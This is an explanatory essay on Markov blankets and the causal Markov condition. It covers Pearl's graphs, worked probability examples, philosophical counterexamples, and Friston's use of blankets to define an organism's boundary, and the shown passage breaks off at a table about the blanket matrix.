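# Markov blankets and the causal Markov condition: can they tell where an agent ends?

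## What is a Markov blanket?

A physical description of the world lists variables, such as positions, temperatures and voltages, but doesn't identify which of them make up an agent. A complete record of the molecules in a pond would include every molecule of a bacterium swimming there, but nothing in the record would distinguish those molecules from the water. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe the standard practice in engineering and physics as drawing an arbitrary boundary around the part of interest and then modelling what passes in and out. A Markov blanket offers a criterion for the boundary. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything beyond it uninformative about what lies within. Whether a set meets this condition depends on probabilities rather than an investigator's choice, which is why people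 who study brains, organisms and artificial agents have hoped to use it to find an agent's edge.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea to help machines reason with uncertain knowledge. The textbook method relied on a full table of probabilities, which was impractical. Pearl (1986) observed in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that such a table has 2ⁿ entries for n yes-or-no propositions, or more than a billion for 30 propositions. He proposed recording only which propositions bear directly on which others, so that a question about one proposition requires looking at only a few neighbours. He called such a set of neighbours a "screening neighborhood", and introduced the name "Markov blanket" two years later in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988).

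### Independence, and how to measure its absence

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities, such as the result of a coin toss or the temperature at noon. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other where they were. Conditional independence is the same relation once a third variable is given. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

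P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z),

where the upright bar reads "given". Bishop (2006) adds that the equation has to hold for every value of the third variable and not just for some. An equivalent form is often easier to use: P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). Somebody who already knows z, and then learns y, has no reason to revise any opinion about x.

For example, the readings of two thermometers in one room rise and fall together, so each is informative about the other. But someone who knows the true temperature, and knows that the thermometers' errors are independent, learns nothing about one reading from the other.

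Independence is a yes-or-no matter, and real systems rarely give a clean yes. Conditional mutual information measures how far they fall short:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(x, y | z) / ( P(x | z) · P(y | z) ) ],

with the sum running over all combinations of values. The result is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X to somebody who already knows Z, one bit being the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. One might expect that knowing more about the background always shrinks this number. It can also grow, and the role of wind in the example further down depends on that.

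### Causal graphs and three patterns

A causal graph is a diagram without loops in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, its direct effects are its children, and all the variables downstream of it are its descendants. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses a graph of five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, each of which can wet the pavement, and wetness makes the pavement slippery.

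Such a graph breaks one large probability into small pieces, one per variable:

P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet).

Each factor involves only a variable and its parents. The step from arrows to this product relies on the causal Markov condition, the assumption that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The name "Markov" refers to sequences in which the next state is independent of past states, given the present one.

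Any three consecutive variables on a path form one of three patterns, which differ in what happens when we learn the middle variable's value.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet → slippery | dependence passes | dependence stops |
| Common cause | rain ← season → sprinkler | dependence passes | dependence stops |
| Common effect | rain → wet ← sprinkler | dependence stops | dependence passes |

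The chain and the common cause match ordinary intuition. Rain is a good predictor of a slippery pavement, but not for someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet. Rain also predicts that the sprinkler is off, because both depend on the season, but knowing that it rained doesn't help someone who already knows the season to predict whether the sprinkler is off.

The common effect is less intuitive. Take two fair coins and a detector that fires if at least one of them lands heads, a small version of a set-up in Pearl's 1986 paper. The coins are independent. If the detector fires, they can't both be tails, so the probability that the first coin is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin is tails, the first must be heads. If we learn instead that the second is heads, that is enough to explain why the detector fired, and the probability that the first is heads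 falls back to 1/2. This is called "explaining away". The coins have zero mutual information when nobody looks at the detector, but share about 0.19 bits on average once its state is known. Neither coin influences the other, and they are dependent only for someone who has seen the detector.

A longer path passes dependence along only if every link in it does. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in the set, or a common effect where neither the effect nor any of its descendants is in the set. Descendants count because they are evidence about the effect. For example, a slippery pavement is evidence of a wet one, so learning that it is slippery also makes rain and sprinkler dependent. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are conditionally independent given the set. Pearl calls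 this test d-separation.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl report in *d-Separation* that the test is sound and complete. Every independence it finds holds in all probability distributions that fit the graph, and it finds all the independences that those distributions share. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. It cannot detect an independence that results from a coincidence in the numbers, such as the one described below.

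### Observing and intervening

The arrows so far need not be causal. The chain and the common cause produce the same independences, so data alone cannot distinguish them. Pearl's 2014 survey gives the general result, which he credits to work with Thomas Verma. Two graphs fit the same distributions if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same common effects of causes that are not directly linked. One can even draw the coins and the detector in a non-causal order, with arrows from the detector to both coins and from the first coin to the second. That graph represents the probabilities correctly, but it hides the independence of the coins. In his 1986 paper, Pearl suggested that people agree on which graph to draw because they put causes before effects.

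The causal reading becomes useful when somebody acts. Observing a variable means finding out its value, whereas intervening means setting the value from outside, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Pearl models each variable as the output of its own mechanism, which takes the variable's direct causes and an independent disturbance as inputs. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrows that point into the variable.

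Somebody who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but somebody who turns it on can infer neither. In the product above, this intervention deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors, so the pavement still gets wet and slippery but the season keeps its original probabilities. Pearl writes the intervention as do(sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from ordinary conditioning on the sprinkler being on.

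### From independence to a blanket

A Markov blanket for a variable T is a set of other variables, B, such that T is independent of all the remaining variables given B. Every variable has a trivial blanket, the set of all the other variables, because that leaves no variables remaining. The useful blankets are small ones, and a blanket is minimal if removing any member would break the independence. Beck and Ramstead note that some authors reserve "Markov boundary" for the minimal set, while others use it interchangeably with "Markov blanket".

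A causal graph gives a small blanket for T without any calculation. Pearl showed in 1986 that T's parents, its children, and its co-parents (the other parents of those children) are together enough to form one. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 20 variables, where one variable has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Those six screen it off from the other 13.

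The reason is visible in the product of factors. Fix every variable except T and ask how the probability of the whole arrangement changes as T takes one value and then another. Most factors do not mention T at all. They stay constant and cancel when one rescales the probabilities for T so that they add up to one. The survivors are the factor for T itself and the factor for each child:

P(t | everything else) ∝ P(t | parents of T) × the product, over all children C of T, of P(c | parents of C).

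The parents appear in the first factor, and the children and co-parents appear in the rest. No other variable appears in the expression, so no other can make a difference to T.

A blanket includes T's parents and children because influence reaches T through its parents and leaves through its children. Co-parents neither affect T nor respond to it, but the three patterns explain why the blanket needs them too. On a path from T up to a parent, the parent is the middle of a chain or a common cause, so knowing it blocks the path. A path down through a child to the child's own effects is a chain, and knowing the child blocks that one too. But the child is also a common effect of T and its co-parents, so knowing the child *opens* the path to the co-parents. Since the blanket has to contain the child, it must also contain the co-parents, which are the only variables that can close this path.

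A group of variables has a Markov blanket too, which consists of all the parents, children and co-parents of its members that are not themselves in the group.

### Food, smell and wind

Five yes-or-no variables describe a small animal and its surroundings. Food nearby causes a smell. The smell causes an internal state, which one can think of as readiness to move. The internal state and the wind together cause movement:

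food → smell → internal state → movement ← wind.

Suppose food is present half the time, and smell matches food with probability 0.8. The internal state matches smell with probability 0.9. Wind is 1 with probability 0.5. Movement is 1 when exactly one of internal state and wind is 1, as if wind moved an animal at rest and stopped one that was trying to walk. Specifying all the probabilities takes ten numbers with the graph and 31 with an unrestricted table of five binary variables.

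Smell is the only parent of the internal state, movement is its only child, and wind is its only co-parent, so its Markov blanket is {smell, movement, wind}. Food is correctly excluded because, when smell is 1, the internal state is 1 with probability 0.9 whether or not there is any food.

Wind is the surprising member, because it is as much a part of the surroundings as the food is. Would smell and movement do without it? Suppose smell is 1. Four cases are possible:

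| Internal state | Wind | Movement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Now suppose that movement is also 1. Only the top two rows remain, and the internal state is 1 with probability 0.45 / 0.50, which is still 0.9. Learning that wind is 0 leaves only the row where the internal state is 1, and learning that wind is 1 leaves only the row where it is 0. Wind therefore removes all the uncertainty that smell and movement leave, so I(internal state; wind | smell, movement) ≈ 0.47 bits. Smell and movement alone (the animal's sensory and active states, in later terminology) are not a blanket, because the independence fails without wind.

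The table shows two more oddities. Movement alone gives no information about the internal state, even though an arrow joins them, because a fair coin scrambles the signal completely. Wind and movement together determine the internal state exactly, so smell is redundant. The minimal blanket in this example is therefore {movement, wind}, which leaves out smell, the direct cause of the internal state, and includes wind, which is part of the surroundings.

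Both oddities come from the particular numbers, not the graph. If the wind blows less than half the time, movement becomes informative by itself. If movement departs from its rule one time in ten, smell matters again. With wind 0 and movement 1, the internal state is then 1 with probability 0.99 when smell is 1, and with probability 0.5 when smell is 0. D-separation cannot detect these numerical coincidences. The parents, children and co-parents always form a blanket, but guaranteeing that none of them is superfluous requires a further assumption. Wind stays in the blanket under either set of numbers.

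Intervening on a variable can change another variable's Markov blanket. If an experimenter holds the animal still instead of watching it stand still, the arrows into movement disappear, so movement is no longer evidence about the internal state or the wind. The internal state then has no child and no co-parent, and smell alone is its blanket. Similarly, an experimenter who releases a scent breaks the link between smell and food. The probability of food is 0.8 after the experimenter observes a smell, but it stays at 0.5 after the experimenter produces one.

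The calculation also assumed that only the internal state was inside the blanket. If we count movement as part of the animal, the inside becomes {internal state, movement} and its blanket is {smell, wind}. If we also include smell, understood as the activity of a nose, the blanket is {food, wind}. All of these blankets are correct, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one. Beck and Ramstead, who are sympathetic to using blankets to find objects, concede that a blanket by itself indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else".

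### Feedback

An animal that moves toward food changes what it will smell next. The obvious graph of the example therefore has a loop, from smell to internal state to movement to food and back to smell. Causal graphs do not allow loops, because the product of factors requires an order in which causes come before their effects.

The usual remedy, which Bruineberg and colleagues mention for models of this kind, is to index each variable by time. This produces an unrolled graph, with one copy of every variable per moment. Movement at moment 5 affects food at moment 6, food at moment 6 affects smell at moment 6, and no arrow points backward in time. Suppose the internal state also persists to some degree, so an arrow runs from each copy of it to the next.

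In this graph, the internal state at moment 5 has two parents, smell at moment 5 and the internal state at moment 4. Its children are movement at moment 5 and the internal state at moment 6. The co-parents are wind at moment 5 and smell at moment 6. The blanket of this state therefore includes the animal's earlier and later internal states, along with a smell that has not yet reached it. To locate the animal's edge, one would presumably find the blanket of the internal state's whole history instead. The recipe for groups then gives the complete histories of smell, movement and wind, and leaves out food at every moment.

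## What does the causal Markov condition say, and when does it fail?

Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. We need this condition to get from the recipe of parents, children and co-parents in a causal graph to a claim about probabilities. In the food example, it makes the internal state independent of food and wind, given smell. It does not imply that the internal state is independent of movement given smell, because the internal state affects movement.

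Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines made the condition a starting point for inferring causes from statistics. In their version, as Frank Arntzenius gives it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, a set of quantities satisfies the condition if each of them, given its direct causes *in the set*, is independent of everything else in the set except its effects. The condition applies to a chosen set of variables, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on the choice. Pearl instead starts from mechanisms and derives the condition as a theorem.

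The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), gives three equivalent forms of the condition for graphs without loops. They are the statement about direct causes, the product with one factor per variable, and d-separation, the rule that blocked paths imply independence. Anyone who uses the product or d-separation on a causal graph therefore assumes the condition.

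### Reichenbach's principle

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. Reichenbach held that if two events happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they must have an earlier common cause. This cause makes each event more likely, and it "screens off" one from the other, meaning that the two events are independent given that the cause occurred and also given that it did not.

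His example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's version, the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.17 overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but they are both ill on 7.3% (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). Given whether the food was bad, the illnesses are independent.

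The causal Markov condition implies this principle. If two variables are correlated, some path between them must contain no common effect. If neither variable causes the other, that path must run through a common cause.

But the principle is also harder to refute than the causal Markov condition, because it requires only that a common cause exist somewhere, while the condition specifies which variables should screen off the correlation. Mathematicians have shown that any ordinary probability model can be enlarged so that every correlation in it has a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. The 2020 entry concludes that the principle can't be falsified without further requirements on what counts as a cause.

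### Why independent disturbances are enough

Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds whenever the graph has no loops and the disturbances are independent of one another. A variable's disturbance stands for all the influences on it that the graph leaves out. Three variables are enough to see why:

food = U₁
smell = f(food, U₂)
internal state = g(smell, U₃)

Suppose we learn that smell is 1. The internal state is then g(1, U₃), so all the remaining uncertainty about it is uncertainty about U₃. Food and smell depend only on U₁ and U₂, which carry no information about U₃. Learning about food therefore changes nothing:

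P(internal state | smell, food) = P(internal state | smell).

The same reasoning covers a graph of any size. Arntzenius (2005) explains in *Notes to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* that once a variable's direct causes are known, its only remaining input is independent of everything except the variable's own effects. This reasoning would fail if the graph had loops. For example, if the internal state also influenced smell at the same moment, smell would depend on U₃, and food and smell together could carry information about U₃.

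The causal Markov condition can fail when the disturbances are not independent. In the original numbers, smell is wrong about food with probability 0.2, and the internal state departs from smell with probability 0.1. Suppose an illness causes both errors, so that the internal state departs from smell only when smell is wrong, and then half the time. Both error rates stay the same, and when smell is 1 the internal state is still 1 with probability 0.9. But when smell is 1, the internal state is certain to be 1 if food is present, and has only a 0.5 probability of being 1 if food is absent. Food now provides about 0.27 bits of information about the internal state beyond what smell provides, even though no arrow joins them and smell is on the only path between them.

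Given the theorem, we have to justify the independence of the disturbances instead of the condition itself. In an example from *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, an essay on causal graphs, all the unknown facts that affect whether a person exercises can go into a single uncertainty term, provided nothing else in the graph correlates with them. The usual justification for this assumption is that causally unconnected disturbances are uncorrelated, which, as the 2020 entry points out, is very nearly Reichenbach's principle again.

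Arntzenius offers a physical reason why the condition holds where it does. Molecular motion is chaotic enough that the microscopic states of two separate places are independent once their large-scale states are given. So when a process splits into two branches that stay apart, the small influences on one branch are independent of those on the other. On this view, the condition follows from statistical mechanics and is reliable for a large class of variables, but it is not a law of nature.

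### From a missing arrow to a blanket

Without the condition, one can still write the probability of everything as a product, but each factor has to mention all the variables that came before:

P(food) · P(smell | food) · P(internal state | smell, food) · …

The causal Markov condition lets us delete food from the third factor because no arrow runs from food to the internal state. The argument for the blanket depended on such deletions. If they aren't justified, the only blanket anyone can guarantee is the trivial one. In the illness example, smell separates food from the internal state in the graph but does not screen one off from the other.

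In 1962 the physicists Penrose and Percival proposed a version of the condition for regions of space and time. It concerns two regions and a third, the barrier, placed so that nothing travelling at or below the speed of light could reach both regions from a shared past without crossing it. They claimed that what happens in one region is independent of what happens in the other, given the complete state of the barrier. Arntzenius notes that such a barrier has to stretch back to the beginning of time. A cell membrane at a single moment is not such a barrier, because whatever crossed it earlier may have left matching traces on both sides.

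### Failures that better variables can repair

The condition fails most simply when a graph omits a common cause. A falling barometer and a coming storm are correlated, though neither causes the other. A graph with only these two variables has no arrow, so it wrongly implies that they are independent. Adding atmospheric pressure, which causes both, corrects the graph. An omitted cause matters only if it affects at least two variables, as a shared program does when it makes two separate computers give the same answer. A cause that affects just one variable is part of that variable's disturbance.

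The right cause may also be present but recorded too coarsely. Suppose the temperature of the room with two thermometers is recorded only as "warm" or "cold". Among the warm days, a high reading on one thermometer still suggests a hotter day and therefore a high reading on the other. In a more extreme example from Arntzenius, a glass of wine contains a single molecule of poison, which is enough to kill, and somebody drinks half the glass. Anyone who swallows the molecule has both hands turn red before dying. Given everything visible beforehand, each hand has a 1/2 chance of turning red, but the chance that both do is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if they were independent. The position of the molecule screens off one hand from the other. He concludes that a common cause principle cannot hold within a class of events whose causes lie outside the class.

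Overlapping variables pose a different problem for the condition. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, a hit on the inner region is always a hit on the outer one, and conditioning on a cause of the throw will not make the two independent. It seems natural to reply that the two hits are not distinct events, but another of Arntzenius's examples shows that distinctness is hard to define.

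Let A and B each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and independent of each other given their common cause. Define D = A + B and E = A − B. When A and B are equal, E is zero and D is not, and the reverse holds when they differ, so D and E are strongly dependent even given the common cause. The algebra gives no basis for calling A and B the real quantities and D and E mere combinations of them, because A is also half the sum of D and E, and B is half their difference.

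Something similar happens in memoryless sequences. For example, a system might have four states in a ring and at each step either stay put or move to the next state, with equal probability. If it starts in state 1, it will next be in state 1 or state 2. If it is "red" in states 2 and 3 and "round" in states 2 and 4, then after one step it is either both red and round or neither. The two properties are therefore perfectly correlated, even given the exact earlier state. An investigator who wants to use independences to find an agent has to choose variables first, and these examples show that the choice can create or destroy the independences.

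Mixing populations can create a correlation between traits, just as omitting a common cause can. Suppose a large body and a dark coat each have probability 0.8 in one colony of animals and 0.1 in another, and the traits are independent within each colony. If we pool the colonies in equal numbers, each trait has probability 0.45. If the traits were independent in the pooled population, they would occur together with probability 0.20, but the actual probability is about 0.33. They are independent again once we condition on colony.

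Time can play the same role as the colony. Elliott Sober observed that bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, so high values of the two tend to coincide, presumably without any common cause. Arntzenius replies that one should condition on earlier values, because this year's bread price is independent of the sea level in Venice given last year's bread price. In an unrolled graph, each variable's earlier copy is among its parents, so conditioning on the parents includes conditioning on the earlier value. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports another defence, that successive years are not independent samples and so do not reveal a correlation in the underlying probabilities. But the entry also notes that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so if that defence excluded every such series, it would exclude Reichenbach's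 own example.

### Entangled particles

For some quantum systems, no plausible choice of variables seems to make the causal Markov condition hold. Physicists can prepare two particles so that their spins cancel. When both spins are measured along the same direction, the results are opposite every time, however far apart the particles are. The quantum state before the measurement does not determine which particle gives which result, so it does not screen off one result from the other.

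Bell's theorem makes it very hard to maintain that a fuller description than the quantum state would screen off the two results from each other. Suppose that the result on one side does not depend on the direction measured on the other, and that the fuller state is independent of the experimenters' choices. If that state also screened off the results from each other, some correlations that quantum mechanics predicts and experiments have confirmed could not occur. Dropping the first assumption appears to conflict with relativity, and dropping the second would require a conspiratorial correlation between the state and the experimenters' choices. Arntzenius therefore concludes that screening off fails.

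The 2020 entry is more cautious. It reports that some common-cause explanations remain possible if one weakens these requirements, and that the stronger requirements concern unobserved causes, so no experiment can test them directly. On that reading, the correlations are not strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle.

### Cartwright's factory

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1999), in *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition*, argued that the condition could also fail for ordinary objects. She imagined a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage by an irreducibly random process. Each time the process runs, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. The process is the only common cause, and neither substance causes the other. The condition therefore implies that, given that the process runs,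 both appear with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The actual probability is 0.8. Even for somebody who already knows that the process is running, learning whether the chemical was produced provides 0.72 bits of information about the pollutant, which removes all remaining uncertainty about whether it was released.

Glymour objected that no such factory exists. An actual counterexample is needed if the condition is a generalisation about the actual world, but a coherent fictional one is enough if the condition is supposed to be a truth about what causation means. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, reply that no scientific evidence excludes such causes. They add the more everyday example of a stone on a mountain top that erodes until it splits at random, with one piece falling down each side. The two masses must add up to the mass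 of the stone, so learning the mass of one piece tells you about the other even if you already know exactly what the stone weighed.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, gave a more general defense of the condition. They argued that it is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so nobody can give up one without the other. Gebharter and Retzlaff report that Hausman and Woodward proposed a missing step in the factory example, the "firing" of the process. Running the process causes a firing with probability 0.8, and a firing always produces both substances. Once we know whether the process fired, observing one substance tells us nothing more about the other, so the condition holds.

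According to Gebharter and Retzlaff, Cartwright replied in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002) that she had never assumed any such step. The disagreement is about where the chance enters. If it enters before the routes to the chemical and the pollutant separate, a variable at the fork will screen them off from each other. If it enters at the fork itself, there is no earlier event to add, and the chemical and the pollutant would share one disturbance, so Pearl and Verma's theorem would not apply.

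The two sides continued to argue over how the condition is linked to manipulation. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and rebuilt it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that a violation would amount to a spontaneous correlation, which people who think of causes as levers do not expect to find. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) rejected their proof as invalid and added that the kind of testability they wanted does not require the condition.

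Later writers have tried other repairs. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives a good argument against postulating a hidden common cause of the chemical and the pollutant. The two substances are uncorrelated when the factory is idle, but a separate hidden cause should still correlate them then, barring a numerical coincidence. Schurz prefers to weaken the condition so that certain causes, while active, need not screen off their effects from one another. Gebharter and Retzlaff keep the condition and add a non-causal link to the graph to represent whatever law or rule fixes how the products are shared out, such as the conservation of mass in the case of the stone. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* proposes a causal model for medicine that drops the condition.

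Each of these repairs changes the blanket. If Schurz is right, a cut through the graph may fail to separate the two sides when it passes through a cause of this kind. If Gebharter and Retzlaff are right, a blanket must also block the non-causal links, which a causal graph does not show.

### Parts that move together

Arntzenius discusses a flock of birds that move together. If the others all follow a leader, the leader's movements are a common cause of theirs. But the flock may have no leader, and each bird may react to insects and hawks while staying close to its neighbours. The correlation between their movements then has no simple common cause, and it would be practically impossible to specify all the influences needed to screen off one bird from another.

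According to Arntzenius, people respond to such cases by treating the whole flock as a single system and no longer looking for a common cause of what its parts do. His other examples are rigid objects and living organisms. If he is right, the causal Markov condition works as well as it does partly because we have already divided the world into objects and chosen our variables to match. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive the boundaries of objects from the condition.

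### Faithfulness and the hidden leak

The causal Markov condition lets us infer an independence from a missing arrow in the causal graph. People who search data for a boundary usually need the reverse inference, from an observed independence to a missing arrow. That requires a separate assumption, faithfulness, which is that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies. The philosopher David Papineau contrasts faithfulness with Reichenbach's principle, which leads from correlations to causal claims, whereas faithfulness leads in the opposite direction.

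In the wind example, faithfulness failed when a fair coin hid the link between the internal state and movement. The next example also violates faithfulness, but is harder to dismiss as a coincidence in the numbers.

Suppose smell copies food exactly, and food also acts on the internal state by a route that bypasses the nose. The table gives the probability that the internal state is 1, with and without this leak.

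| Food | Smell | No leak | Leak | Ever observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no |

The leak makes a difference only in the bottom two rows, which never occur. Anyone who knows the smell also knows whether there is food, so the conditional mutual information between food and the internal state, given smell, is exactly zero with or without the leak. No amount of passive observation will distinguish the two cases. An investigator who assumes faithfulness will conclude that food acts only through smell, and will be wrong if there is a leak.

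An experiment can show whether there is a leak, which is one reason some proposed tests for agency rely on interventions. The experimenter has to hold the smell fixed while adding or removing food, say by releasing an artificial scent, because otherwise the smell changes with the food. With the scent on, if there is no leak, the internal state is 1 with probability 0.9 whether or not there is food. If there is a leak, the probability falls to 0.5 when the food is removed.

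Exact copying is common in deterministic systems. Arntzenius points out that if a system's state at one time determines its state at every other time, then for any quantity, some later quantity fixes its value. Given the later quantity, the earlier one is independent of everything else, even though the later one did not cause it. Such systems therefore routinely violate faithfulness, although the quantities involved are often too scattered to measure.

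Almost exact copying causes much the same problem. If food is present half the time and smell matches it 999 times in 1,000, the leak shows up in the data as only 0.0007 bits. An investigator could easily mistake that for noise, even though removing the food while the scent stays on still lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

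## How did the blanket become a proposal about where an organism ends?

Until about 2012, few people outside computer science had heard of Markov blankets, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston was already using them in his models of the brain. The models estimated several groups of unknown quantities at once, and he used each group's blanket, in Pearl's sense, to work out which other quantities its estimate depended on. Bruineberg and colleagues trace a different use of the term to his papers from 2012 onwards, in which the blanket became a boundary between a living thing and its world.

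In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that such boundaries are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances. If the parts of a system affect only their near neighbours, distant parts can affect each other only through the parts between them, and those form a blanket. His standard example is a cell membrane. He also required the pattern of influences to change slowly compared with the states themselves. This excludes a candle flame, because gas molecules stream off its surface so fast that no pattern lasts. He claimed that anything behind a lasting blanket will appear to perceive its surroundings and act to preserve itself. That claim extends the free energy principle, which he had proposed in 2006 as a theory of the brain.

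### The free energy principle in outline

"Free energy" here is a statistical quantity that borrows its name from physics. It starts from surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of a sensory state. An organism that keeps its average surprise low keeps returning to a limited range of sensory states, as a body does when it holds its temperature near 37 °C. But calculating surprise exactly can mean summing over every possible cause of a sensory state, which is rarely practical. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never smaller than surprise. In its simplest form,

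free energy = −log₂ P(sensory state) + D(q, p),

where p stands for the correct probabilities of the external states given the sensory state, and q for the probabilities that the internal states supposedly encode. D measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when they agree.

In the food example, smell has the value 1 with probability 0.5, so its surprise is 1 bit. Given the smell, the correct probability of food is 0.8. If the animal's internal states encode 0.8, free energy is 1 bit. If they encode 0.5, it is 1.32 bits. Better perception can therefore lower free energy to 1 bit but no further. To lower it more, the animal would have to act to reach more probable sensory states, but there are none here, since both values of smell are equally probable.

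Friston had argued that organisms must minimise free energy because otherwise their sensory states would disperse and they would cease to exist. He came to think this somewhat tautological, and in 2013 he reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy.

The new argument starts from a system that has settled down, so that the share of time it spends in each state no longer changes. Its state must tend to drift, by a winding route, towards the states it occupies most often, because random disturbances would otherwise scatter it. Internal and active states do not respond directly to external states, so their drift can depend only on an average over the external states that tend to accompany the blanket's present state. They therefore move as if guided by the probabilities of external states. If we choose to read the internal states as encoding those probabilities,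 their movement lowers free energy. The argument works only if the blanket makes internal and external states conditionally independent, which critics later disputed.

### Four groups of states

The principle divides everything into four groups of states. External and internal states lie on either side of the blanket, which consists of sensory and active states. The table shows what each group corresponds to in Friston's example of a cell, and which groups may influence it.

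| Group | In a cell | May respond to |
|---|---|---|
| External | surroundings | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory | surface of the membrane | external, sensory, active |
| Active | filaments that support the membrane | internal, sensory, active |
| Internal | the rest of the interior | internal, sensory, active |

The scheme allows every arrow except those from internal to sensory states, from external to active states, and directly between internal and external states in either direction. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this is more permissive than most models of perception and action, which have a simple loop from the world to the senses, to internal states, to action and back to the world.

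The forbidden arrows follow from how Friston builds the partition. He takes the parents, children and co-parents of the internal states as the blanket, then calls a blanket state sensory if any external state influences it, and active if none does. By definition, external states can't influence active ones. Internal states can't influence sensory ones either. If one did, the sensory state would be its child, and any other parent of that child would be a co-parent and belong to the blanket. No external state could then influence the child, so it wouldn't be sensory. Including the co-parents makes the scheme consistent, but it also causes the trouble described below.

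### The simulated soup

Friston illustrated the idea with a "primordial soup" of 128 particles, which one can think of as large molecules. The procedure was as follows.

1. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities. The electrochemical quantities follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos.
2. Particles less than one unit apart affect each other. Electrochemically, each particle responds to the states of its neighbours. Mechanically, particles repel each other strongly at very short range, and attract each other more weakly if their electrochemical states are similar. Friction slows them down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together.
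3. Friston picks a third of the particles at random and bars them from influencing the others electrochemically. They still respond to their neighbours, and they still push and pull on them.
4. The simulation runs for 2,048 seconds. With most settings the particles fly apart, fall back, and settle into a restless cluster after about 1,000 seconds.
5. A matrix A records which particles influenced which at any time in the last 256 seconds. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if particle j influenced particle i.
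6. From A he calculates a blanket matrix, B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. B links each particle to its parents, children and co-parents. He then scores the particles by the leading eigenvector of B, which gives a high score to a particle with links to other high-scoring particles, and labels the top eight internal.
7. He uses B again to find the blanket of those eight, and divides it into sensory and active particles.

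Of the 128 particles, eight were internal, 38 formed the blanket and 82 were external. The internal particles ended up close together with the blanket around them. Bruineberg and colleagues find this arrangement unsurprising because, if particles influence only their near neighbours, the particles that influence a cluster will surround it.

Friston then looked for signs of life by testing whether the electrochemical activity of the internal particles could predict how the external ones moved. For five of the 82, the statistical link was stronger than any he found after running the external movements backwards in time, which would destroy a real link. This is good evidence of dependence across the blanket but weaker evidence of perception, because the analysis used internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, so it was not a forecast. Friston compares the effect to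 pendulum clocks that synchronise through a shared beam, and asks whether the internal states register external events or cause them.

In another test, Friston blocked the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. The cluster broke up each time, whereas it held together when he left it alone. He took this as a sign that the structure maintains itself. However, the particles he had blocked at the start also drifted to the edge of the soup, so blocking the members of any cluster might disperse it, whether or not it had a blanket in any interesting sense.

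### The blanket matrix on a small network

The matrix is easier to check on the five variables from the food example:

food → smell → internal state → movement ← wind.

A has four entries equal to 1, one for each arrow. Each column of A lists the children of one variable, and each column of Aᵀ lists its parents. The product AᵀA counts the children that each pair of variables has in common, so it finds co-parents. The table gives the column for the internal state in each matrix.

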